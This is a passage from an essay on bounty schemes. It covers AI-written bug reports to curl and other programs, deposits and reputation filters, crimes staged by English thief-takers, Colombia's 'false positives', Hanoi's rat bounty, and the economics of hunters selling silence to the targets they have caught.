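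By July 2025 the project was receiving about two reports a week. Only 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20 percent were "AI slop," plausible AI-generated text about flaws that did not exist. Three or four of the seven people on the security team checked each report, and each spent between thirty minutes and three hours on it, though some had only about three hours a week for curl. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours checking reports for every genuine vulnerability.

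Stenberg tried milder remedies before ending the bounty. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he began asking hunters whether they had used AI. A few people answered truthfully, and then the admissions stopped. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports had fallen substantially by late February, but acknowledged that the move to GitHub might explain part of the fall. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

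Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that low-quality AI-written reports had almost disappeared by April. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and 15 to 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024.

Ending the bounty probably helped, but it cannot explain why the number of unpaid reports then doubled. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, including those of the web browser Firefox, whose owner, Mozilla, still pays bounties. Better AI models therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

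The better reports created a different problem, because someone must fix each genuine vulnerability. Twice as many reports with three times the success rate means about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to recover. Since late October they have handled the less serious reports in public, partly hoping that more people will share the work.

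### How other programs responded

The shortage of people to fix flaws also led HackerOne to pause new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on March 27, 2026. The fund, which HackerOne runs, had paid for reports of flaws in widely used free software since 2013. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the number of flaws people find and the capacity to fix them. The fund had given 80 percent of each reward to the finder and 20 percent to the project, a split that makes sense when finding flaws is harder than fixing them. The pause also ended funding for the bounty at Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

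Other programs kept paying but became more selective. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) directs rewards toward original research and away from results that existing tools or Mozilla's own checks would produce anyway. In July, GitHub split its program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). HackerOne introduced automated tools to help customers check large numbers of AI-generated findings. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, had seen more high-quality reports written with AI and warned against rejecting every report that used it.

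Worthless reports had not disappeared everywhere. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing imaginary bugs. By early October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

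The curl project stopped paying bounties and later reported that its slop was gone. Six months after that report, Google was still offering bounties and still receiving slop. This is weak evidence that bounties attract worthless reports, because the two programs cover different software and Google's name may attract more beginners.

### Floods of tips to a regulator

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect a similar flood of tips at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Their paper *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (2024) argues that the sender of a frivolous tip loses nothing, even though the tip takes up the SEC's time. A tip can rest entirely on public documents if the sender adds original analysis, and language models are good at searching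 large numbers of documents. The SEC was already receiving more than 50 tips a day.

Their claim that tips are free does not hold for deliberate lies, which are risky because whistleblowers submit tips under penalty of perjury, as Buccirossi and colleagues point out. But perjury law does not punish someone for sending a weak tip that they believe, or a true tip about something trivial.

Schneier and Sanders also describe companies that would send tips without wanting the bounty. A firm with something to hide could report minor violations throughout its industry so that the SEC takes longer to reach the firm's own case. It could also report its own small offenses to distract from a large one. In the earlier example, a guilty firm that sent the 900 extra reports itself would cut its expected fine by $31.5 million. Lowering the bounty would not discourage this firm, and neither would a penalty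 for false reports, because all of its reports could be true.

If AI-written tips increase, the SEC can use AI to sort tips or give priority to lawyers it trusts. Schneier and Sanders worry about the second response because a few law firms already have a large influence on which cases the agency pursues. More AI-written tips could increase those firms' influence by leaving staff less time to read tips from anyone else.

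### Deposits and fees

A deposit is money that the hunter pays when filing and gets back if the report proves correct. It works like the penalty f, except that the program collects it in advance and does not have to find the hunter afterward. For curl's average bounty of $1,100, a deposit of $58 would deter anyone who expected a 5 percent chance of success, even if writing the report cost nothing. A researcher with a 70 percent chance would forfeit an average of $17 in deposits per report. If checking a bad report costs $150, a $150 deposit would also pay for the check, so the money for checking would grow with the number of bad reports.

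Deposits are less effective at deterring people who overestimate their chances. Stenberg believes many of the people who sent slop to curl thought they were helping. Someone who thinks a worthless report has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,100 will risk any deposit smaller than $1,100. They may stop after losing a few deposits, but a program that attracts new hunters every week will keep receiving worthless reports from people who have not yet learned their real odds.

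For large rewards, the deposit shuts out the people whom the program most needs. With a $10 million reward and a 5 percent chance of wrongful conviction, the deposit would have to be about $526,000. A law firm or an investment fund could pay that, but most employees could not. They would need a backer to put up the money in return for part of the reward, and the backer would want to see the evidence first. That might screen out weak cases, but an insider would have to reveal the secret to another party.

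A deposit can also corrupt the people who judge reports. If they keep the deposit when they reject a report, they profit from rejecting good ones. Sending forfeited deposits to someone else removes this temptation, but then the deposits no longer pay for checking reports.

A nonrefundable fee avoids this conflict because the program collects the same amount whatever it decides. With the $1,100 bounty, any fee between $55 and $770 would deter a hunter with a 5 percent chance of winning it while leaving an expected profit for one with a 70 percent chance. But honest hunters, including volunteers who never wanted a reward, would also pay the fee on every report.

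Unlike a deposit, a fee also makes true but trivial reports expensive. But to stop the firm in the SEC example, the fee would have to exceed $35,000 per report ($31.5 million / 900), which would exclude most ordinary whistleblowers.

Stenberg considered a refundable charge in 2025 and rejected it for the time being. He thought it would be hostile in a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money. Handling international payments and disputes would also have added work for a team that was trying to reduce it.

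### Reputation and penalties

A program can instead limit reports to people who have been right before. Node.js received more than 30 reports between December 15, 2025 and January 15, 2026, more than its security team could handle, so it began to require a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past reports. At first newcomers could still send a limited number of reports. On February 19 the project stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from anyone without a score, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Newcomers must now contact a member of the security team through a chat service.

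A bad report can damage the record a professional hunter has built up and put future income at risk. That risk doesn't deter someone who can abandon an account and open another. The bounty company Bugcrowd therefore argues that programs need to know who is submitting, and it limits how many reports new researchers can send.

Checking reporters' identities and favoring those with a track record suits bug hunting, where the same people file many reports, but not whistleblowing. An employee who discovers a fraud may file only one report in a lifetime, and so has no record to show. The employee may also need to stay anonymous to avoid retaliation, which conflicts with identity checks. If the program favors established hunters, the employee has to go through one of the law firms that Schneier and Sanders already consider too powerful.

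Penalties after the fact exclude the fewest people, because hunters don't need money or a record in advance. But they deter only hunters the state can identify and reach. A criminal penalty also requires proof that the hunter lied, which is difficult when the hunter believed an AI's mistake. Penalizing every failed report would avoid this problem, but it would also punish honest hunters whenever a court wrongly acquitted a guilty target.

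Another response is to pay for checking instead of reports. HackerOne joined a program called Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI funds experts who confirm vulnerabilities in important free software before maintainers see them. The experts also help write and test the repairs. In the announcement, *Patch the Planet*, Sherrets and Singh observe that automated tools have made reports easier to file than to confirm. The program protects maintainers' time, but it gives up the main advantage of an open bounty, which is that a stranger with useful information can come forward and be paid for it.

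Programs can keep that advantage if they require evidence that is easy to check. Curl's maintainers now ask for a *reproducer*, a short program that triggers the flaw. If it doesn't, the team can reject the report without reading hundreds of lines of explanation. If it does, people still have to judge whether the flaw matters. An employee reporting accounting fraud has no equivalent of a reproducer.

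## When do hunters create the offenses they report?

Easily checked evidence helps stop hunters from reporting offenses that never happened, but it does much less against a hunter who causes an offense and then reports it accurately. Someone in New York who persuades a driver to leave the engine running can film it clearly, and a penalty for false reports would not apply because the report is true.

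### Inducing, staging and inventing

A hunter who has no offense to report can induce, stage, or invent one. *Inducing* an offense means persuading someone to commit it, as the English hunters of 1744 did when they paid people to beg. *Staging* one means having confederates play some of the parts, usually including the victim's. The target may believe the crime is real but is the only person it can hurt. *Inventing* one, or framing, means accusing someone of a crime that never took place. This is profitable when the odds of winning a false case are good enough.

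The hunter's calculation has the same form each time. Let B be the bounty, p the chance of a conviction, C the cost of arranging the offense, q the chance that someone exposes the scheme, and L what the hunter loses if that happens. The expected profit is

p × B − C − q × L

Suppose the bounty is $10,000, the chance of conviction is 80 percent, and setting up the offense costs the hunter $500. The hunter expects to make $7,500 before accounting for any punishment. If one in twenty such schemes is discovered, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $150,000 to remove the expected profit.

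Inventing a crime takes little effort, but the target may have an alibi. Inducing one takes more work and requires a target who can be tempted, but it leaves real evidence and a defendant who cannot truthfully deny the act. Staging one adds a cooperative victim who is certain to identify the culprit, but it also adds confederates, any of whom could reveal the scheme.

According to Garoupa and Klerman, a hunter can profit by paying someone to break the law only if the bounty is larger than the penalty. This assumes that the person knows about the plan and bears the penalty. But a truck driver usually does not own the truck, so the company pays the $350 fine for idling. If a hunter gives the driver $20 to keep idling, and the tribunal finds the company guilty 90 percent of the time, the $87.50 bounty is worth about $79 to the hunter, for an expected profit of about $59. Keeping the bounty below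 the fine does not prevent this deal, and it does not protect a target whom the hunter has deceived.

A milder practice is to wait for an offense instead of preventing it. A hunter who has filmed a truck idling for two minutes could ask the driver to switch off the engine and earn nothing, or film for another minute and one second and earn $87.50. This practice would be very hard to prohibit because the hunter has not lied or tempted anyone. It does little harm when the offense is idling, but much more when it is robbery.

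### What England paid for a conviction

England used these incentives for more than a century. In the late 1600s, victims of serious crimes often did not prosecute, because finding the culprit took time, courts charged fees, and many victims did not want to be responsible for a hanging. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted the case to conviction. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how later statutes extended the £40 reward to counterfeiting, burglary, housebreaking, and returning early from transportation (penal exile to the colonies).

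In 1720 a royal proclamation added £100 to the reward for convicting someone of a street robbery within five miles of the center of London. Further proclamations kept the extra £100 in force for most of the period to June 1752. While it was in force, convicting one London robber paid £140, at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year.

The Treasury paid the rewards, and payment depended on the verdict. Highway robbery carried a mandatory death sentence, although the Crown pardoned many of the condemned. Jurors who wanted to spare a defendant could convict on a lesser charge, and then nobody received a reward. But Clayton and Shoemaker found rewards for 94.7 percent of the people fully convicted of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court.

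Judges divided each reward among everyone who had helped, typically seven people. The median share of a £40 reward was £3 15s (£3.75), which was welcome but not enough to live on. A gang could earn much more by supplying the victim, the witnesses and the men who made the arrest, and so collecting every share. The division of the reward seldom prevented this, because judges were short of time and often approved a list that the prosecutors had agreed among themselves.

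### Jonathan Wild

Londoners called people who made a business of catching thieves *thief-takers*. In the 1710s and 1720s, theft victims paid the most famous, Jonathan Wild, to get their property back, and the state paid him for convictions. *London Lives*, a history of crime and poverty in the eighteenth-century city by Tim Hitchcock and Robert Shoemaker, explains how each business supported the other. Thieves brought Wild stolen goods because he could have them arrested if they refused. When a thief disobeyed him, or became worth more as a convict, Wild could prosecute him and collect the reward.

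The Transportation Act of 1718 gave Wild another hold over convicts who came back from the American colonies before their sentences ended. Returning early was a felony, and the charge was difficult to deny. Wild could turn them in whenever he liked, and as convicted felons they could not testify against him.

Jonathan Wild often let petty thieves keep stealing until he could prosecute them for a crime that carried a reward. Petty offenders earned him nothing, so he appears only three times in the records of Bridewell, the prison that held them. He probably created crimes too. History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General* says he likely organized many of the thefts he solved, and Clayton and Shoemaker count him among the thief-takers who staged crimes and had innocent men convicted.

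Juries trusted Wild. Between 1716 and 1724 they convicted 82 percent of the defendants he testified against at the Old Bailey, compared with 63 percent of defendants overall, and acquitted all six for whom he testified. Wild knew London's thieves well and could choose his cases, so some of the difference may be because more of those defendants were guilty. But a jury that hears only about the robbery cannot tell whether the hunter discovered the robber or had been managing him for years.

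The government prosecuted Wild in 1725 and hanged him on May 24. It had charged him with taking money for returning stolen goods without pursuing the thieves, which Parliament had made a capital crime in 1718. The case therefore targeted his trade in stolen property and left the reward system unchanged. The Treasury was still paying rewards five years later, including £1,300 in December 1730 alone.

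Courts did become more suspicious. Between 1730 and 1732, John Waller repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery. According to Clayton and Shoemaker, many jurors and judges distrusted him. Several of his cases ended in acquittals. He got a few men convicted, but doubts about his evidence saved all but one of them from execution.

In the same decade, judges began to let defense lawyers cross-examine witnesses in felony trials, which English courts had forbidden for centuries. According to the legal historian John Langbein, they did so because prosecutors were making more use of solicitors to prepare witnesses and because the rewards had increased the danger of false testimony. Cross-examination lowers p, the chance of conviction, when witnesses have invented a crime, because they may contradict each other. It is less useful when the crime was induced, because witnesses can truthfully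 describe what the defendant did.

### The Deptford robbery of 1754

Stephen McDaniel led a gang of thief-takers that both invented and staged robberies. In one case, the gang accused a porter named Joshua Kidden of robbing Mary Jones, who was working with them. The pamphlet *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan* (1755) lists McDaniel, John Berry and a man named Blee among the witnesses whose testimony convicted Kidden. He was hanged on February 4, 1754. London Lives reports that he insisted on his innocence to the end, and that even the prison chaplain believed him.

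The gang's next known scheme used a real theft and a false victim. It went as follows:

1. The gang chose Deptford, in Kent, just outside London. It seems to have avoided the Old Bailey by then, and the people of Deptford offered their own reward for catching robbers, on top of the £40 from the state.
2. Blee, the gang's agent, helped to recruit two youths, Peter Kelly and John Ellis.
3. In July 1754 the youths robbed James Salmon on the highway. Salmon belonged to the gang.
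4. The gang had the youths arrested and gave evidence against them at the Kent assizes, the county's criminal court, in August. The court condemned both to death.
5. Joseph Cox, the local high constable, had already discovered the plan. *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*, Cox's own account, says that he seized Blee and hid him so well that the gang could not find out where he was. Cox then arrested McDaniel, Berry, Salmon and James Egan at the assizes, and the youths escaped execution.

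Two convictions would have brought the gang £80 from the state. If the four men and Blee had split it equally, each would have received £16, nearly five months' expenses for an artisan's family. Suppose they put the chance of conviction at 80 percent and spent £5 on the arrangements. Their expected joint profit would have been £59, not counting the parish reward. If they expected to be punished for one such scheme in twenty, the punishment would have had to be as bad as losing £1,180 to deter them.

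The punishment for the Deptford conspiracy was much lighter than the one Kelly and Ellis had faced. An Old Bailey jury convicted the four men in February 1756. *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009) quotes a newspaper report from the time that each man had to stand in the pillory twice and provide a financial guarantee of good behavior for three years.

In June another jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Jones of murdering Kidden by falsely accusing him. The court sentenced them to death, but they were never executed. London Lives suggests that lawyers may have doubted that perjury could legally amount to murder, or that officials may have feared what the three would reveal about the officials' own involvement. It cites the historian Ruth Paley, who argues that the authorities had tolerated thief-takers for so long because any move against them risked exposing corruption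 throughout London's criminal courts. If Paley is right, the gang had good reason to expect that q, the chance of exposure, would stay low.

The number of people the gang condemned is uncertain. According to the title of a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, the gang swore away seventy lives and received £1,720 from the Treasury. These figures are hard to reconcile, since £1,720 would pay for only 43 rewards of £40, and fewer if some cases earned £140. The pamphlet was also written to shock, so neither number deserves much confidence.

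### Salaries alongside rewards

Henry Fielding, the novelist and London magistrate, had begun looking for an alternative before the Deptford scandal. In 1749 he started assembling a small group of constables, former constables and thief-takers, later known as the Bow Street Runners. He paid them a retainer to pursue serious offenders, which gave him some control over whom they arrested. In 1752 he persuaded the government to stop offering the extra £100, and from 1753 it gave him £200 a year toward the force.

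The change was incomplete because the Runners could still collect the £40 rewards, and Fielding's budget depended on them doing so. He also had to recruit people who already knew how to find thieves. There is some evidence that his recruits included McDaniel and Berry, and London Lives says Fielding dismissed McDaniel in 1751.

Fielding also asked the government to limit rewards to the people who made the arrest, which would have given his men larger shares. The Attorney General refused because the law also entitled the people who discovered and prosecuted the offender to a share. The request shows that even a reformer's force could come to depend on the bounty. Granting it would also have given victims and witnesses less reason to come forward, when the rewards were originally meant to encourage them to do so.

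### What the rewards did to prosecutions

Scandals show that some hunters created offenses, but not how often. Clayton and Shoemaker instead studied payment records for 2,251 rewards and identified 588 people who received shares. They then compared these records with trials at the Old Bailey and in six western counties.

The £100 reward lapsed three times between 1720 and 1752. The Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more defendants for highway robbery when the reward was in force than when it was not. But Clayton and Shoemaker acknowledge that the Crown offered the reward when it believed robbery was increasing, so more robberies could account for some or all of the extra trials. In the second half of 1750, prosecutions stayed high even though the reward had lapsed, during a panic about crimes by returning soldiers.

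Verdicts changed too. Between 1720 and 1751, when the £100 reward was usually available, juries found 52.8 percent of people accused of highway robbery guilty of the full charge, compared with an average of 32.6 percent for all offenses. But the overall conviction rate for offenses that carried rewards, which includes convictions on lesser charges, was not unusually high. Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that juries could still be skeptical, but that prosecutors and witnesses pressed harder for the full conviction on which their payment depended.

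The figures for the western counties complicate this explanation. Between 1748 and 1752, juries there fully convicted 52.3 percent of people accused of highway robbery, almost exactly the London rate, although the £100 reward did not apply. The £40 reward did apply, and it may have been large enough to affect testimony by itself. Jurors may also have thought that highway robbery deserved the full penalty more than other thefts did. In either case, the extra £100 seems to have had little effect on verdicts, even if it brought more cases to court.

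None of these figures directly measures created offenses. An extra trial might mean that a reluctant victim had decided to prosecute, as Parliament intended. It might also mean that a prosecutor had exaggerated an ordinary theft into a robbery, that a thief-taker had waited for a petty thief to do something worse, or that a gang had staged the robbery. Nobody knows how many robberies took place, so the court records cannot separate these possibilities.

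### Were corrupt thief-takers typical?

Clayton and Shoemaker think that historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers. They found the names of 485 people who shared in rewards from 1728 to 1733. Of these, 91.5 percent received money at only one of the 28 court sessions with surviving records. Among the 255 whose role they could identify, 80 percent were victims or ordinary witnesses. Many had answered a cry of "stop thief" or happened to see something. Apart from the Wild and McDaniel scandals, they found little evidence of widespread corruption.

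They also credit thief-takers with useful work. In 1728 John Wright, whose house had been burgled, hired a man named Mombray to search for the suspect. Mombray obtained the warrants, had the suspect arrested at his brother-in-law's house, and received £12 of the £40 reward. A bounty should pay for this kind of work, which Wright did not want to do himself and no public detective would do for him.

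The argument is a good corrective, but a staged robbery that succeeds leaves the same payment record as a real one, with a victim, some witnesses and a convict. A gang can also rotate its members so that few names recur. The named recipients in the study come from London, while the McDaniel gang seems to have taken its cases elsewhere in the early 1750s. Paley believed that corruption among thief-takers was endemic, and Clayton and Shoemaker reply only that nobody can estimate how many were corrupt.

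Counting people may also understate the influence of professionals. In the surviving London lists for 1749–1751, thief-takers and Runners made up 12 of 74 recipients but shared in 5 of 11 rewards. The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with most people claiming once and a few regulars appearing in nearly half the cases. London Lives, which Shoemaker also co-wrote, reports that gangs that staged crimes were flourishing around 1750. The two works agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over what the typical claimant was like. For someone designing a bounty, the typical claimant matters less than the damage a few dishonest ones can do, and in England each false case could end in a hanging.

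### The scandal of 1816 and the end of the rewards

The Treasury kept paying rewards after the McDaniel trials. In Clayton and Shoemaker's samples, the number of £40 rewards rose from an average of about 117 a year across 1727–1731 and 1748–1752 to about 300 a year in 1780–1784. Executions rose as well. Between 1783 and 1787, London hanged 231 people for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, over two-thirds of its executions.

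By then the public had begun to call the rewards "blood money," and the defense lawyer William Garrow used this to discredit witnesses. In a housebreaking trial in 1785, he asked a thief-taker what price he would get for the defendants' blood, and the jury acquitted them. Buccirossi and colleagues describe the same weakness, that a reward can make a witness less persuasive.

In 1816 the Deptford scheme happened again inside the force that Fielding had founded to replace men like McDaniel. A London court convicted George Vaughan, an officer of the Bow Street patrol, of conspiring to induce a group of youths to commit a burglary so that he and his accomplices could collect the rewards. Vaughan had a public position, but the reward gave him the same reason to create crimes that a freelance hunter had.

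A parliamentary committee took evidence that year on how London was policed. John Townshend, a Bow Street officer with more than thirty years' experience at the Old Bailey, called officers "dangerous creatures" because they could tip the balance in a close case and profit from doing so. John Shelton, the court's clerk, thought that rewards probably distorted witnesses' testimony. Parliament abolished the automatic rewards in 1818. Clayton and Shoemaker report two concerns behind the decision, that rewards encouraged perjury and that they made juries reluctant to convict.

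In the following ten years, highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking fell from 10.5 to 6.8 percent of all Old Bailey trials. The number of these trials still rose slightly, because prosecutions for every kind of crime were increasing after the Napoleonic Wars. The fall in their share suggests that rewards had been drawing cases into court, but it doesn't show how many of those cases were false.

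### Colombia's "false positives"

After Álvaro Uribe became Colombia's president in 2002, the government pressed the army for results against guerrillas, and commanders judged units largely by the number of fighters they killed. Soldiers could earn money, leave, medals and promotions for kills. Some units murdered civilians, placed weapons beside the bodies or dressed them in guerrilla clothing, and reported them as enemies killed in combat. Colombians call these killings *false positives*.

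The best-known victims were young men from Soacha, a poor city beside Bogotá. In 2008 recruiters promised them work in another part of the country, where soldiers killed them and presented them as guerrillas. In February 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a transitional court created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, announced that at least 6,402 people had been killed this way between 2002 and 2008.

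The hunters here were soldiers, and much of their reward was a better career, so this was not strictly a bounty scheme. But they weighed the same factors as a bounty hunter would. Their chance of success, p, was close to 1 because there was no trial, the army itself decided whether a dead person had been a guerrilla, and the victim could not contradict the report.

Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, tested whether the incentives mattered by comparing municipalities before and during the period when the army rewarded killings. False positives increased more where colonels rather than generals commanded a larger share of the local brigades. Colonels had more to gain from good results because they still hoped for promotion. False positives also increased more where local courts were weaker and soldiers had less reason to fear an investigation.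 The first comparison varies B in the formula and the second varies q, and both results go in the direction the formula predicts.

The study cannot establish the motive for any particular killing, and the army did not assign colonels to municipalities at random. But where colonels were more common, local courts also deteriorated during the same period and security did not noticeably improve, which makes the incentives look even worse. One possible explanation is that people who profit from false cases also have a reason to weaken whoever might investigate them.

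In 2007 the defense ministry began to rank captures and surrenders above killings. After the Soacha case became public in 2008, Uribe dismissed 27 officers and soldiers, and civilian investigators took a larger part in examining deaths that the army attributed to combat. Reported cases then fell sharply. Because the reforms overlapped, it is hard to tell which reduced them most, but the new ranking gave soldiers less credit for a killing, and the investigators made a false report riskier.

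### Hanoi's rat tails

A bounty can also worsen a nuisance that is not an offense, such as a rat infestation. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, paid residents one cent for each rat they killed. The officials accepted a tail as proof, which spared them from handling the carcasses. They then noticed live rats without tails. Some hunters were apparently cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Inspectors also found people raising rats on the edge of the city, and the government ended the bounty.

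This account comes mainly from the historian Michael Vann, who found the records in French colonial archives and described them in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). It is much better documented than the popular story of a cobra bounty in British Delhi, for which no reliable contemporary record seems to exist. The evidence that people bred rats is decent, but it comes from officials explaining why their own program had failed, and it does not show how many people did so or how many tails came from farms.

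### Which controls worked

In England, Colombia and Hanoi, the government paid for a conviction, a body or a tail, each of which hunters could manufacture. It also relied heavily on the hunters' account of where these came from, which the person or animal involved could not convincingly dispute. In England, Kelly and Ellis had really taken Salmon's property, and without Blee they would have struggled to prove who had arranged it.

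Punishing the people responsible was not enough. The prosecutions of 1756 broke up one gang but left the £40 reward in place, and sixty years later Vaughan used nearly the same method. Salaries did not solve the problem either while officers could still earn rewards. The English rewards stopped creating crimes only when Parliament stopped paying them, and Hanoi's government also stopped paying its rat bounty. Ending a bounty also gives up whatever honest reports it was buying. Colombia instead changed what it rewarded and let outsiders check the results, which is a more useful precedent for a program that wants to keep its hunters.

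A program that still pays for convictions could investigate how the hunter learned of the offense. Payment records would help if they showed the same people appearing repeatedly as victims, witnesses and hunters, or the same hunter present before each crime. The program could also refuse the bounty to anyone who encouraged the offense or helped commit it. This rule would have disqualified the whole Deptford gang, but only after someone discovered Salmon's connection to the rest.

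That discovery is most likely to come from a confederate, as it did in 1754. Hanson's proposal to let hunters earn bounties by catching other hunters would give confederates a reason to talk, and the fear of betrayal might keep gangs from forming. But a confederate could also stage a crime to collect the bounty for exposing it, by proposing the plan, recruiting the others and then turning them in. To prevent this, the program would have to pay a confederate who joined someone else's scheme but not one who started it, and each member of a gang would then have a reason to say that the idea came from another.

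## When do hunter and target make a private deal?

A guilty target needs any hunter who has found the evidence to stay quiet, much as a gang that stages robberies needs its own members to stay quiet. Whenever the bounty, B, is smaller than the fine, F, the hunter and target can both gain from a secret payment between the two amounts, as with New York's idling fines.

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* describes a hypothetical hunter who finds a laboratory secretly training a dangerous AI model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million. The lab offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent. If the hunter accepts, the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty and the lab pays $35 million less than the fine. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off. A lab that expects to make such a deal has much less to fear from being caught.

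The state could close the gap by paying the hunter the whole fine, but *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* argues for a large gap. Hanson's formula for the fine includes what hunters and insurers spend, and competition should push hunters' spending up to about the bounty. Suppose the lab's offense does $35 million of direct harm, insurers spend $5 million and the bounty is $10 million. If hunters always catch the offender, the fine should be $50 million. If the bounty were $45 million of a $50 million fine, hunters' spending would account for most of the harm. The state might then do better to legalize the activity, unless that made it much more common. This argument is hard to reconcile with Hanson's advice elsewhere to keep the fine and the bounty close.

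### What makes silence hard to buy

One of the obstacles to these deals that Hanson lists is that another hunter may find the same evidence, or buy it from the hunter the target has just paid. If the chance of this is s, buying one hunter's silence saves the lab an average of (1 − s) × $50 million. This risk lowers the price of silence, but since the hunter will accept as little as $10 million, the deal fails only if s is above 80 percent.

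Another obstacle to a private deal is that a hunter who has taken $15 million still has the evidence and can demand more. Hanson expects targets to spread out their payments for this reason. At 5 percent interest, a $10 million bounty would earn the hunter $500,000 a year. If nobody else is likely to expose the lab, it can therefore buy the hunter's silence one year at a time for slightly more than $500,000 a year, without needing a court to enforce the deal. This would cost the lab far less than the fine.

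The hunter may also be bluffing. Someone with no evidence could contact the lab, record its offer and use the recording to prove the lab's guilt. Negotiating saves the lab $35 million if the hunter's evidence is real, but in a sting like this it leads to a $50 million fine that the lab would otherwise have escaped. The lab should therefore refuse to talk when more than about 41 percent of approaches are stings. Hunters with real evidence can reassure the lab by showing it a sample, so stings would work best where evidence is hard to show without giving it away.

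### Keeping hunters and insurers apart

Hanson thinks these obstacles are not enough to prevent private deals when the fine is much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large. The state would then have to prohibit such deals. Under fine-insured bounties, the insurer pays the fine and would therefore do the bargaining, so the state would also have to prohibit most contact between insurers and hunters. Hanson expects these rules to be easier to enforce against hunters than against police officers, who protect each other, but still not easy.

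The prohibition makes crime prevention harder. Suppose a hunter notices that the lab is preparing to break the rules. The lab's insurer would pay $12 million for a warning that saved it $50 million, and the hunter would earn more than by waiting for the offense and collecting the bounty. Waiting becomes the hunter's best choice if the hunter and the insurer may not talk, but letting them talk would allow them to use a conversation about prevention to negotiate over a crime that has already happened. Hanson would give up the hunters' help with prevention, since insurers watch their clients closely and will often be the first to suspect a coming crime. He says this partly reverses his earlier position on blackmail.

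Insurers could also buy and sell evidence. In a short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, an insurer buys documents showing that a company's site is unsafe. The insurer uses them to set the premium for a scientist whom the company wants to hire, but doesn't report the company because it lacks conclusive proof. After the company fails, the insurer's executives are rumored to have secretly sold the documents to its founder for much more than they cost. The problem is realistic because an insurer needs to buy information about risks to price its policies, and the same information is valuable to the people it incriminates.

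Hanson might let amateurs sell their silence. An amateur who finds evidence by chance has spent little to get it, so these deals waste few resources. But employees who learn of a dishonest company's offenses through their work are also amateurs in this sense, and they are the greatest threat to it. If the lab can settle with them for $15 million, its expected penalty falls as much as if it had paid a professional.

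### How many witnesses can a target afford?

A lab that wants to hide an offense has to pay everyone who could prove it. If n people each have enough evidence for a conviction, and each could earn the bounty by reporting first, the lab must pay each of them at least B. Silence is affordable only if

n × B < F

| People who can each prove the offense | Least the lab must pay them in total | What the lab saves on a $50 million fine |
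|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $0 |
| 6 | $60 million | −$10 million |

With five witnesses, the lab gains nothing by paying for silence. If the state doubles the fine to $100 million and leaves the bounty unchanged, it takes ten witnesses to remove the lab's gain.

The calculation assumes that any one witness can secure a conviction. If the court needs evidence from two of the five, the lab can pay four to stay silent and ignore the fifth. The deal is then profitable again even at $10 million each, or $40 million in total.

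It also assumes that the witnesses bargain separately. If five employees report together, they split one $10 million bounty and get $2 million each. The lab could offer them $15 million jointly to stay silent, or $3 million each. But any one of them could break the agreement, report alone and collect the full $10 million, so the deal holds only if they trust each other or the lab can keep paying them over time.

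Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* argues that large criminal groups are almost certain to break up under these incentives. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of 20 will report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 50 members it is 92 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because a group can choose loyal members and frighten them all at once. The estimate suits a company with many ordinary employees better than a small criminal family.

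Adding witnesses can make matters worse when none of them has proof. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who may abuse several people, each of whom can accuse him. When the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains, each victim becomes more willing to report if others are likely to report too. Accusations then depend so heavily on what victims expect of each other that they can become almost useless as evidence of what happened. In the model, this leads to a high rate of crime, and one remedy is a smaller punishment. The arithmetic of rival hunters therefore applies much better to documents and recordings than to one person's word against another's.

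### Supervisors who check each other

In 1986 Jean Tirole modeled bribery in an organization with three levels: a principal who sets the rules, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes this as the first study of bribery in such a hierarchy. In a bounty scheme, the state is the principal, the target is the agent and the hunter is the supervisor.

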